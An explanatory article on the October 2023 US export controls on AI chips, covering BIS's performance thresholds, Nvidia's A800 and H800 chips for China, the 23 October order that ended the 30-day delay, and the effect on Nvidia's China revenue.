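# The early enforcement of the October 2023 US export rules on Nvidia's AI chips

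## US controls on AI chip sales to China before October 2023

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department announced tighter export rules on chips for artificial intelligence (AI), due to take effect on 17 November. Six days later the US government told Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for such chips, that the new licence requirement already applied to its most powerful data-centre products. Nvidia disclosed the notice on 24 October in a Form 8-K, which US-listed companies file to report important events between their regular reports. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), the filing named five chips: the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

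Nvidia had designed two of those five chips, the A800 and the H800, to comply with an earlier round of US controls. That round began in August 2022 with an order to the company that took effect immediately.

### Licences and effective dates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its regulations list goods, software and technology by classification number and state which destinations need a licence. Where a licence is required, nobody may export the item to that place or buyer without permission from BIS. The first general controls on AI chips bound for China set a "presumption of denial" for most licence applications, meaning that exporters should expect a refusal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). BIS still expected the new chip requirements to bring in about 1,600 more applications a year.

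The requirement also applies to chips that never pass through the United States. This matters for Nvidia, which designs its products and pays other companies, many in Asia, to make and assemble them. Under a foreign direct product rule, US controls cover a chip made abroad if the seller knows it is going to China and either the chip or the plant it comes from is the direct product of certain US technology or software.

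Thea Kendler, then the BIS official in charge of export administration, told an advisory committee that BIS had released the October 2022 rule on 7 October and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 13 October (Kendler 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). The rule took effect in stages. Controls on chipmaking equipment applied on release, restrictions on the activities of US persons on 12 October, and controls on AI chips on 21 October, two weeks after release. A delay before a new licence requirement starts gives companies time to deal with finished goods in warehouses or at sea and to work out which of their products the rule covers.

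BIS eased the introduction of the controls in other ways. Goods on the dock or on their way to port on 7 October could ship without a licence if they left before 7 November. A temporary general licence, valid until 7 April 2023, let many foreign and American companies keep assembling, testing and distributing the chips in China for customers elsewhere, but did not allow sales to Chinese end users. BIS said this licence and a model compliance certificate were meant to give companies time to become familiar with the new controls.

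The law did not require BIS to give any of this time. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US rulemaking, normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, take comments and then wait before the rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from all three steps, and BIS added that the rule would be exempt anyway because it concerned military and foreign affairs. The October 2022 rule was therefore an interim final rule, which takes legal effect without a prior proposal and is open to public comment afterwards (in this case until 12 December). American companies nevertheless usually get a few weeks to ship goods that customers have already ordered and sometimes paid for, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*.

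### The letters of August 2022

BIS can also restrict a single company's exports without changing the regulation for everyone. It does this by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that certain exports now need a licence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced BIS's authority for the Nvidia letter to section 744.21 of the export regulations. That section lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military user, or serve a military purpose, in China, Russia or four other countries. The firm noted that BIS rarely used such letters.

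BIS can notify a company with few formalities. Its October 2022 rule included a parallel power covering supercomputers and chip factories, under which only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration could give or direct a notice. The notice could be oral if a written one followed within two working days. A company that received no notice still had to obey the general rule.

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* quotes the company's filing on the order. The government cited the risk of military use, and the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that reached thresholds for both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. On 31 August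 Nvidia disclosed the order, and its American rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) disclosed restrictions of its own. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, Fortune (2022) reported.

The public learned from the companies themselves which ones had received letters. BIS said in September that it had written to specific companies about AI chips, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). By early November Michael McCaul, a Republican member of the House, was asking the Commerce Department to give Congress the letters. He also wanted to know why some firms with relevant products had received them and others had not, and why some appeared to have exemptions and grace periods.

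McCaul's question points to the main drawback of using letters. Lincoln Daily News' *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip and tool*, a Reuters report from September 2022, explained that letters let the department skip lengthy rule-writing but bind only the companies that receive them. Turning them into a regulation would extend the limits to other US companies with similar technology, including firms trying to challenge Nvidia and AMD. In the eight weeks between the notice to Nvidia and the start of the general chip controls on 21 October, these controls would not have stopped a competitor without a letter from continuing to sell an equally powerful chip to China.

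### The two thresholds of the October 2022 rule

The October 2022 rule was the first US rule to restrict sales to China of AI chips as a class. BIS justified it mainly by citing China's military modernisation, arguing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS also cited the use of AI to surveil Chinese citizens.

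The rule defined the chips by their performance, and a chip came under control only if it met both of these conditions:

- **Computing power:** the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Chip-to-chip data rate:** the chip could send and receive a combined total of 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting traffic with its working memory.

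The multiplication in the first condition makes chips that work on numbers of different lengths comparable. A chip can usually perform more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so counting operations alone would overstate the performance of chips that work on short numbers. In BIS's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both score 4,800. If a chip scored differently at different bit lengths, its highest score counted. The October 2023 rule kept this measure under the name total processing performance.

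The second condition, a high data rate, matters because companies train large AI models on many chips, often thousands, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. A powerful chip with slow links spends more of its time waiting for the others, and the loss matters most in the large clusters and supercomputers that worried BIS. High data rates alone are common in networking equipment. By requiring both processing power and high data rates, BIS aimed the rule at chips suited to large AI clusters and left out products such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card.

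Both thresholds were very close to the A100's specifications. The chip performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 4,992, only 4% above the threshold. Its data rate is 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the threshold. The rule had an obvious weakness because it covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by keeping a chip below whichever threshold mattered less to its customers.

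### How Nvidia made the A800 and H800

On 7 November 2022, a month after BIS released the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800. To meet the rule, Nvidia had reduced the chip's data transfer rate but kept the computing power of the A100. Lee (2022), in the Reuters report *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found specifications on a Chinese distributor's website that listed the A800's chip-to-chip transfer rate as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. Lenovo Press, which publishes technical guides for the server maker Lenovo, lists the A800 at 312 trillion operations per second, the same as the A100.

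Nvidia said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. This was fast, but the company had known since the August letter that the government would judge its future chips on both measures. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". Programming mattered because the rule also covered any chip that a user could program to reach 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, and the department declined to comment.

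Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, called the A800 a repackaged A100 designed to avoid the restrictions, but also a clear step down for a data centre that runs thousands of chips together. The A800 matched the A100 on jobs that ran on a single chip, but it had a third less bandwidth between chips, which affected customers building large training clusters.

The H800 followed in March 2023 as the Chinese version of the H100, Nvidia's newer and much faster flagship. Nvidia declined to say how the two differed, but a chip industry source in China told Reuters that the main change was a data rate of about half the H100's, according to TelecomLead's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*, the product guide for the plug-in card version, gives the data rate as 400 gigabytes per second and the 16-bit speed as 1,513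 trillion operations per second. The speed figure assumes a technique for skipping zeros in the calculation. Without it, the speed is about half as high, which still gives a score of about 12,100, two and a half times the threshold.

Another difference from the H100, according to the guide, is lower performance in 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations, including those used in weapons design, rely on this high precision. AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so the reduction had little effect on AI developers.

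| Chip | Computing power score (threshold 4,800) | Chip-to-chip rate in GB/s (threshold 600) | Licence needed for China under the October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 (card) | about 12,100 | 600 or more | Yes |
| H800 (card) | about 12,100 | 400 | No |

Nvidia could sell the H800 freely in China but not the A100, even though the H800 had more than twice the computing power. The controls did reduce performance somewhat in large clusters. They also added to Nvidia's expenses and workload, as the company moved some testing, supply and distribution work out of China and Hong Kong. But Chinese companies could still buy the computing power of each new generation of Nvidia chips.

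In its report for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2023, Nvidia warned investors that the US government could change the rules at any time and restrict the A800, the H800 and even gaming products such as the RTX 4090. The company wrote that it might then be left with stock it could not sell and no way to develop replacements.

### What Chinese companies bought

Chinese companies soon began buying the new chips. By November 2022, at least two major Chinese server makers were advertising machines with the A800, including one that had previously used the A100. In March 2023, Nvidia said that the cloud computing units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, were using the H800. Chinese developers later trained prominent AI models on the H800.

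Reliable totals for A800 and H800 deliveries to China are hard to find. Nvidia's filings from the period give no count, and they assign revenue to countries by billing address, which may differ from the final customer's location. Many large cloud and internet companies also buy Nvidia's chips through server builders and other intermediaries.

The $400 million that Nvidia had said was at risk in a single quarter just after the first controls was about a tenth of its worldwide data-centre revenue for that quarter, which Nvidia (2022) reported as $3.83 billion. StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2023 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of Nvidia's results call, records that alternative products for China largely made up for the loss, although Chinese demand was weak and the company expected it to stay weak for another quarter.

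A year later the share was larger. In a letter quoted by Verdict, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, wrote in November 2023 that China and other affected destinations had consistently contributed about 20–25% of data-centre revenue. This is the best figure available, since it comes from the company's own accounts, but it overstates China's share by including sales to every other country that the October 2023 rule had brought under the licence requirement. It also covers all the products that now needed a licence, so it cannot be compared directly with the earlier $400 million, which covered only the A100 and H100.

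Chinese companies had also ordered advanced Nvidia chips far ahead. The October 2023 rules put about $5 billion of undelivered orders at risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2023) summarised on 1 November. Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and had been trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the rules took effect in mid-November.

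## The October 2023 rules and their 30-day delay

By October 2023 Chinese companies had been buying the A800 for almost a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided that its 2022 thresholds were too narrow. In the preamble to the October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) wrote that some chips not covered by the old thresholds could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. It named no products, but the description fits the A800 and H800.

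The chip rule was one of three that BIS announced on 17 October. Another tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment. The third added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, to the Entity List. This is BIS's register of foreign organisations subject to special export licence requirements.

### What BIS wanted to prevent

As in 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was mainly concerned about military uses of AI. It now argued that advanced chips could train "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones, and that China could use these for unmanned combat systems, target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks. BIS also repeated its concerns about surveillance and faster military decisions in its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

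One commenter on the 2022 rule had objected that China's military systems mostly use older chips made in China, which US controls hardly affect. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help design advanced weapons depend on advanced chips. This reply answers the objection more directly for weapons design than for AI. For AI, BIS based its argument on what frontier models could do and on China's stated ambitions, and did not point to a Chinese weapon that already relied on such a model.

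BIS said it applied the controls to civilian as well as military buyers because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. According to BIS, the policy made it much harder for exporters and the US government to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes.

The other problem was evasion. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China that contained such chips. It also wanted to prevent evasion through third countries, especially those with commercial and research ties to China in AI.

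### Why BIS dropped the data-rate test

Nvidia had avoided the old rule with the A800 and H800 by lowering little more than their data rate. BIS removed the data rate from the test, citing public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis of how the old rule had affected national security.

One passage of the preamble contradicts this. When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of the data rate, BIS answered that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. But the new thresholds contain no data rate, and BIS announced its removal in the press release, so the answer is probably a drafting error.

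BIS remained open to the idea that slow links could make a powerful chip safer to export. It asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train the most capable models, and suggested that it might exempt products with such limits. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate quickly with one another, but the group's connection to anything outside it would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The A800's rate of 400 gigabytes per second was far above that limit. BIS also wanted designs that would be hard to circumvent, and suggested that each chip could use tamper-proof cryptographic keys to recognise the others in its group.

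### The new thresholds

The new test begins with total processing performance (TPP), the 2022 rule's score of speed multiplied by bit length. Companies had complained that the old rule didn't define the "operations" it counted. The new definition counts each multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as chipmakers' data sheets usually do, and excludes speed gained by skipping zeros.

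Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only the parts that perform logic and have three-dimensional transistors.

BIS lists AI chips under the classification number 3A090, which it now divided into two categories. A chip belongs in 3A090.a if it meets either of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more

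A less powerful chip belongs in 3A090.b if it meets either of these:

- TPP of 2,400 or more but less than 4,800, and performance density of 1.6 or more but less than 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and performance density of 3.2 or more but less than 5.92

BIS added density because a limit on TPP alone would have let manufacturers replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each have the same combined score as one chip at the 4,800 threshold. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls into 3A090.a if its area is 270 square millimetres or less, about a third of the A100's.

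A manufacturer can still avoid the thresholds by spreading the same performance over a larger area, but larger chips cost more to make. At a TPP of 1,600, a chip needs more than 500 square millimetres to stay out of both categories. At 2,400, it needs more than 1,500, almost twice the area of the A100. A TPP of 2,400 was therefore close to a practical ceiling for data-centre chips that a company wanted to sell in China without involving BIS.

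### Gaming chips and the 25-day notice

Gaming chips, like AI chips, pack more performance into each square millimetre with every generation, so the density thresholds would have caught more and more of them. BIS therefore exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 from the 3A090 licence requirement, whatever their density, if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

For chips in the middle, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which lets a company export without a licence if it meets certain conditions. It covers data-centre chips in 3A090.b and chips in 3A090.a that are not for data centres, including the most powerful gaming cards. Data-centre chips in 3A090.a do not qualify.

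To use the exception for China, an exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then decide whether the export can go ahead or needs a licence. Later shipments under the same order need no further notice. The exception never covers military users or uses. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with about 200 licence applications from the new requirements.

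The rules distinguish data-centre chips from other chips partly by how they are marketed, although a gaming card can also train AI models. BIS asked for comments on how to define the distinction more precisely.

### How the rule classified Nvidia's seven chips

On 17 October Nvidia (2023) told investors in a Form 8-K that the new licensing requirement covered products "including but not limited to" seven chips. It also covered future chips that reached the thresholds and systems containing any covered chip, such as Nvidia's DGX and HGX computers. Nvidia did not say in the filing which chips needed a licence for China and which might qualify for the notice procedure.

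The table makes that separation. It uses Nvidia's published peak speeds without zero-skipping and chip areas of about 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800, 814 for the H100 and H800, and 609 for the other three.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | For data centres | Category | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | 3A090.a | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | 3A090.a | Licence |
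| H100 (card) | about 12,100 | 14.9 | Yes | 3A090.a | Licence |
| H800 (card) | about 12,100 | 14.9 | Yes | 3A090.a | Licence |
| L40S | about 5,900 | 9.6 | Yes | 3A090.a | Licence |
| L40 | about 2,900 | 4.8 | Yes | 3A090.b | 25 days' notice |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | 8.7 | No | 3A090.a | 25 days' notice |

The A800 and H800 now had the same status as the chips they were based on. The rule distinguishes even between products that Nvidia makes from the same chip design, such as the L40, L40S and RTX 4090. The L40 performs about 181 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 2,900, well below 4,800. Nvidia rates the L40S at twice that speed, which puts it above 4,800 and in the strictest group.

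The RTX 4090 is about 10% above the 4,800 threshold, so the exclusion for weaker gaming chips does not cover it, but exporters can use the notice procedure for it because it is a gaming product. A week later, Nvidia disclosed that the start date had moved for five of the seven chips on this list. It did not name the other two, the L40 and the RTX 4090.

Nvidia did not expect the requirement to have a meaningful effect on its near-term results, because worldwide demand for its products was strong. Its financial quarter also ended on 29 October, so under the original timetable the requirement would not apply until the next quarter. The company warned that in the longer term the requirement could delay product development, make it harder to support existing customers and lead it to move operations out of some of the affected countries. It said it might apply for licences but could not be sure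 of getting them, or of getting an answer in time.

### Countries and licence decisions

BIS extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to more than 40 countries in its groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). It exempted close partners that also belonged to groups A:5 or A:6. Nvidia listed Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among the countries affected, and Israel as exempt. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licences for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Elsewhere it presumed approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. Such companies needed a licence for these chips anywhere in the world, so they could not avoid the rule by buying through foreign subsidiaries. The rule did not stop them from renting computing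 power in someone else's data centre, and BIS asked for comments on how to regulate that.

### Why BIS allowed 30 days

After the October 2022 rule, one commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to wait longer before enforcing new controls, so that companies could study them and set up compliance programmes. Another complained that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on the rule. BIS agreed that longer delays could reduce confusion and improve compliance, but argued that they could also defeat the purpose of the controls. If the 2022 rule had come with a six-month delay, it wrote, buyers in China would have had time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. For the 2023 rules, BIS set a 30-day delay, except where it considered an earlier date necessary. The Entity List additions, for example, took effect on the day they were announced.

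BIS did not explain why 30 days was the right length for AI chips, which in 2022 had come under control only two weeks after that year's rule was released. Its argument about stockpiling also applies to a short delay, though less strongly. The rule did not limit how many A800s and H800s a supplier could ship to China before the deadline, so the quantity depended on how many finished chips were available and how quickly companies could move them. Nvidia reportedly tried to deliver some of its 2024 orders early, so the risk was real.

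Exporters also had less protection for goods in transit than in 2022. The October 2023 chip rule has no clause for goods already on their way to port, so companies had to complete existing orders within the 30 days or apply for a licence. BIS did provide a temporary general licence, valid until the end of 2025, that let companies headquartered outside the affected countries assemble, test and distribute the chips there, provided the chips were for customers elsewhere.

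The 30-day delay gave exporters barely enough time to use the notice procedure for chips that qualified. An exporter that wanted to ship an L40 or RTX 4090 to China under the exception on 17 November had to notify BIS by 23 October. BIS hoped to accept notifications before the rule took effect, but had not yet opened the procedure when it released the text.

As in 2022, the law did not require BIS to delay the rules at all. A November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips took effect only three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also said in its October 2023 press release that it could take "party-specific actions", meaning measures against individual companies, alongside general regulations.

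### The timetable

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 October | BIS announces the rule and releases the text |
| 18 October | The rule goes on public inspection at the Federal Register |
| 25 October | The Federal Register publishes the rule |
| 17 November | The rule takes effect |
| 18 December | The public comment period ends |

Official and company documents gave different effective dates. The BIS press release gave 16 November, 30 days after the announcement. The legally binding date is the one in the published rule, 17 November, which is 30 days after public inspection began. Nvidia told investors that the rule would take effect 30 days after publication, which would have been 24 November.

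## The order of 23 October 2023 and the reactions to it

Nvidia filed its *Form 8-K* (2023) with the Securities and Exchange Commission at 9 a.m. on 24 October 2023, half an hour before the US stock market opened. In the main sentence, which Tom's Hardware quoted, Nvidia wrote that the "United States Government" had told it on 23 October that the licence requirement was "effective immediately" for products with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more that are "designed or marketed for datacenters". Nvidia named five: the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

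The order came two days before the Federal Register published the rule and 25 days before the rule's effective date of 17 November. TechNode's *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China* (2023) gave the second interval as 24 days, probably because the BIS press release had given 16 November as the effective date. Nvidia's financial quarter had six days left, so the requirement began in that quarter instead of the next.

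### Five chips out of seven

The L40 and the RTX 4090, two of the seven products that Nvidia had named a week earlier, kept their original date because each met only one of the order's two conditions. The L40 is a data-centre chip but has a TPP below 4,800, and the RTX 4090 is above that threshold but is a gaming card.

Reporters found this hard to follow. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the order also covered the L40 and RTX 4090. TechSpot's *US export restrictions could cost Nvidia $5 billion in lost orders* suggested that the RTX 4090 was exempt from the new rules because it was not a data-centre product, then added an update about Chinese reports of a coming ban. The rules did cover the card, but its start date was still 17 November. From then, exporters would have to notify BIS before shipping it to China.

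The order was also narrower than the rule's strictest category, 3A090.a. It ended the delay only for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, while 3A090.a also includes some less powerful chips with high performance for their size. One of these appears to be Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip. Its published speed and size give it a TPP of about 1,900 and a performance density of about 6.6, enough for 3A090.a, but the TPP is far below the order's threshold. Nvidia did not name the L4 on 17 October, but its *2024 annual report* lists it among the covered products.

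For sales to China, the order affected only the A800, H800 and L40S, which Nvidia could still sell there freely on 22 October. The A100 and H100 had needed a licence for China since August 2022. Nvidia did not mention any limit by destination, so for these two chips the order probably mattered in countries that the October 2023 rule had added, such as Vietnam. According to the annual report, the government had already told Nvidia between May and July 2023 that it needed a licence to sell certain A100 and H100 products to some customers and regions outside China, including parts of the Middle East.

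### The letter and its legal basis

The rule itself still had a start date of 17 November when the Federal Register published it two days later, although Nvidia's wording could suggest that the government had changed that date. Nvidia's immediate obligation must therefore have come from a separate order. The company did not say in its filing which agency had contacted it, in what form or under what legal power.

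On 31 October the Wall Street Journal, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Nvidia had received a letter, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. According to TechSpot's summary of the same article, the Commerce Department sent the letter.

These details suggest that BIS sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, as it did in 2022. BIS probably relied again on section 744.21 of the export regulations, which covers military uses and users. It can use this power whether or not a general rule already restricts the item, so it did not have to wait for 17 November. BIS could instead have used its similar power over exports for supercomputers, but this would have made little practical difference to Nvidia.

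If the order was such a letter, it bound only Nvidia. A server maker or distributor that already held A800s outside China could in principle have kept shipping them there until 17 November, unless BIS had written to it as well. Nvidia sold many of its chips through such intermediaries, so the 30-day delay may still have applied to chips it had already sold.

### Whether AMD and Intel received similar notices

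The companies' filings do not settle this. In its annual report for 2023, AMD listed the products it could no longer ship to China without a licence, including its MI250 and MI300X AI chips, but did not mention an early notice in that passage. An early start would have changed little for AMD, since the MI250 had needed a licence for China since 2022 and the MI300 series was not yet on sale. On 21 November, Fortune (2023) still described the series' launch as upcoming.

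Intel had more at stake because it had begun selling its Gaudi 2 AI chip in China in July. On 24 October it said only that it was "reviewing the regulations", according to Reuters (2023). Two days later Intel published its quarterly report. The section for events that would otherwise require a Form 8-K lists only a corrected certificate of incorporation, not an export order.

This is weak evidence that BIS wrote only to Nvidia. US companies have to disclose what is important to investors, and Intel might not have considered a notice about one product with modest sales important enough. But AMD disclosed its 2022 restrictions within days of receiving them, so a notice to another company would probably have left some trace.

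### The $5 billion of undelivered orders

The Journal's article also named Alibaba, Baidu and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, among the buyers who had placed the $5 billion of orders for 2024, as Lim reported in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (2023). Nvidia had been trying to fill some of these orders before mid-November.

Some Chinese companies had also tried to protect themselves by ordering the L40S, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Shares Sink On Report Of $5bn China AI Chip Cancellations*. This was a sensible precaution under the 2022 rule because the L40S had no fast chip-to-chip links for BIS to restrict. It failed because BIS dropped the data-rate test and the L40S exceeded the limit on computing power alone.

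Most of the $5 billion loss came from the rule, although many news reports attributed the full amount to the order. Any chip due for delivery after 17 November would have needed a licence even without the order. The order itself blocked only the chips that Nvidia could have shipped to its customers in the 25 days before then.

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of about $14.5 billion for the quarter that ended on 29 October, and its chief financial officer said China and the other affected destinations accounted for 20–25% of it. At that rate, 25 days of sales to those destinations were worth roughly $0.8 billion to $1 billion. To deliver all $5 billion before the deadline, Nvidia would have had to ship at least five times as fast as usual.

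Nvidia could have pushed deliveries above the normal rate by taking chips from other customers or from stock. But demand exceeded supply in every market, and a spokesman said that advanced chips often take a long time to build, according to the South China Morning Post's *US chip maker Nvidia's shares drop after report of cancelled China orders*. The order probably stopped shipments worth one or two billion dollars, which is a large quantity of hardware but well below the figure in the headlines.

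### Why the government ended the delay

The government did not explain the decision at the time. A BIS spokesperson declined to comment to Export Compliance Daily, and the Commerce Department declined to comment to Reuters. Nvidia described the order in its filing and again in its annual report, but gave no reason for it in either.

Officials most likely wanted to stop a last-minute rush. BIS had argued in the rule's preamble that a long delay would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile, and by the Journal's account a supplier and its customers were trying to use even a short one. The order's scope is consistent with this explanation, since it covered the chips most useful for training large AI models and left out a gaming card and two weaker data-centre products.

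On 17 October, BIS made the Entity List additions effective at once but delayed the controls on the most powerful chips by 30 days, which suggests that it did not yet expect a rush of shipments. Officials either learned of Nvidia's delivery plans after the announcement or found within the week that they had underestimated how many chips could leave in 30 days.

The evidence is still circumstantial. The press summaries of the Journal's article mention the delivery plan and the letter together, but they quote no official connecting them. The plan also doesn't explain why the letter included the A100 and H100, because Nvidia already needed a licence to ship those chips to China. BIS may have wanted to stop buyers in newly covered countries from stocking up, or it may have used a general formula that happened to include the two older products.

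Another possible reason is that exporters of these particular chips had little use for the delay except to ship before it ended. They had no notifications to prepare and little hope of a licence for China.

### Reactions to the rules and to the new date

Most of the public criticism came before 23 October and concerned the rules themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, warned on 17 October that overly broad controls imposed without allies could hurt American companies and push foreign customers towards other suppliers. China's Ministry of Commerce said the next day that it firmly opposed the rules and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) reported on 18 October that investors were also unhappy.

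On 17 October Nvidia had told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect from the rules. A week later it said the same of the "accelerated timing", giving the same reason in almost the same words. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that the company would sell the chips to other buyers.

That was largely realistic, since Nvidia could use its manufacturing capacity to make H100s for other countries. Finished A800s and H800s were harder to redirect, because customers outside the restricted countries could buy the faster originals. Nvidia had warned earlier in the year that new controls might leave it with stock it could not sell. It evidently thought the amount of such stock was too small to affect its results. In November it repeated that the rules had made no meaningful difference so far.

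Nvidia's share price fell in response to the Journal's article on 31 October. The South China Morning Post reported a fall of about 5%, to the lowest level in almost five months. Lim reported a drop of about 2.5% in early trading, followed by a recovery. Investors had known for a week that the date had moved, so the news to them was mainly the size of the Chinese orders and the prospect of cancellation. The fall is therefore better evidence of how much they expected the rules to cost than of their view of the lost 25 days.

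After the article appeared, an Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune that the company was allocating its advanced chips to a "wide range of customers" in the United States and elsewhere. TechNode had reported on 26 October that Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese customers could no longer obtain any AI products from Nvidia. This was an exaggeration, since they could still buy the L40 and RTX 4090 without a licence for another three weeks, though neither was a close substitute for the H800 for training large models.

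Supporters of tighter controls, including Michael McCaul in 2022, had already questioned grace periods. The October 2023 order partly met this objection by ending Nvidia's delay, but any competitor that had not received a letter kept its own.

### Notice or a closed window

The argument for ending the delay depends on how long AI chips last. A data centre can use an H800 for years, so a chip delivered in early November 2023 would have added to China's computing power long after the rule took effect. BIS wanted to limit how much computing power Chinese developers could assemble, and every shipment before the deadline worked against that aim. The announcement itself could also have done harm if it led buyers to rush to get chips sooner than they otherwise would have.

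The opposing argument is that companies need to be able to trust a published date. The rule permitted sales until 17 November, and Nvidia or some of its customers presumably arranged production, transport and payment around that date. If the government can withdraw such a date without warning or explanation, exporters have less reason to plan an orderly end to their sales and more reason to ship everything on the first day. They may even start before the announcement, when they only suspect that new controls are coming.

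Unpredictable controls can also weaken American suppliers in the long term. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that the possibility of further controls had already reduced demand for its products and helped competitors whose chips were less likely to be restricted. It complained that the government evaluated licence requests in "a closed process that does not have clear standards". Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, and it was writing about all the controls, of which the October order was a small part. Still, a Chinese buyer who had ordered the H800 and then the L40S as a precaution, and lost both, had good reason to look for a domestic supplier.

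The argument for closing the window seems stronger for these five chips. Exporters needed little time to prepare, Nvidia expected no meaningful near-term cost, and shipments worth perhaps a billion dollars or more depended on whether the window stayed open. The delay was more useful for products like the L40 and RTX 4090, whose exporters had to learn a new procedure. Even for those products, it was partly a last chance to sell, because according to the annual report the notice procedure had still not led to any approvals for customers in China.

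BIS could have avoided much of the conflict by writing the distinction into the rule, with an immediate start for the most powerful data-centre chips and a 30-day delay for everything else. This would have prevented last-minute exports of those chips by every manufacturer and distributor at once. BIS could also have exempted goods already on their way to port, as it had in 2022. Companies would then have known on 17 October what they could still ship, and Nvidia would have had no reason to hurry deliveries that the government stopped six days later.

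## What followed for China sales, Chinese AI developers and later US controls

### Nvidia's China sales after the cut-off

Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached a record $14.51 billion in the quarter that ended on 29 October 2023, six days after the order. China and the other affected destinations usually accounted for 20–25% of data-centre revenue, which would be about $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion for that quarter. Nvidia expected sales to these destinations to fall sharply in the next quarter, but it expected growth in other regions to more than offset the loss.

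Both forecasts proved correct. In the quarter that ended on 28 January 2024, data-centre revenue rose to $18.4 billion even though sales to China "declined significantly" because of the licence requirements, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. Fortune (2024) reported that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, put China's share of that revenue at a "mid-single-digit percentage" and expected about the same for the following quarter. If she meant 4–6%, Nvidia's data-centre sales to China had dropped to between roughly $0.7 billion and $1.1 billion. The fall in China alone was smaller than a comparison with the earlier figures suggests, because those figures also included the other destinations.

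Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the fiscal year was $47.5 billion. If the affected destinations supplied 20–25% of data-centre revenue in the first three quarters and China supplied 4–6% in the fourth, their combined share for the year was about 14–18%. China's share was probably near the lower end of that range.

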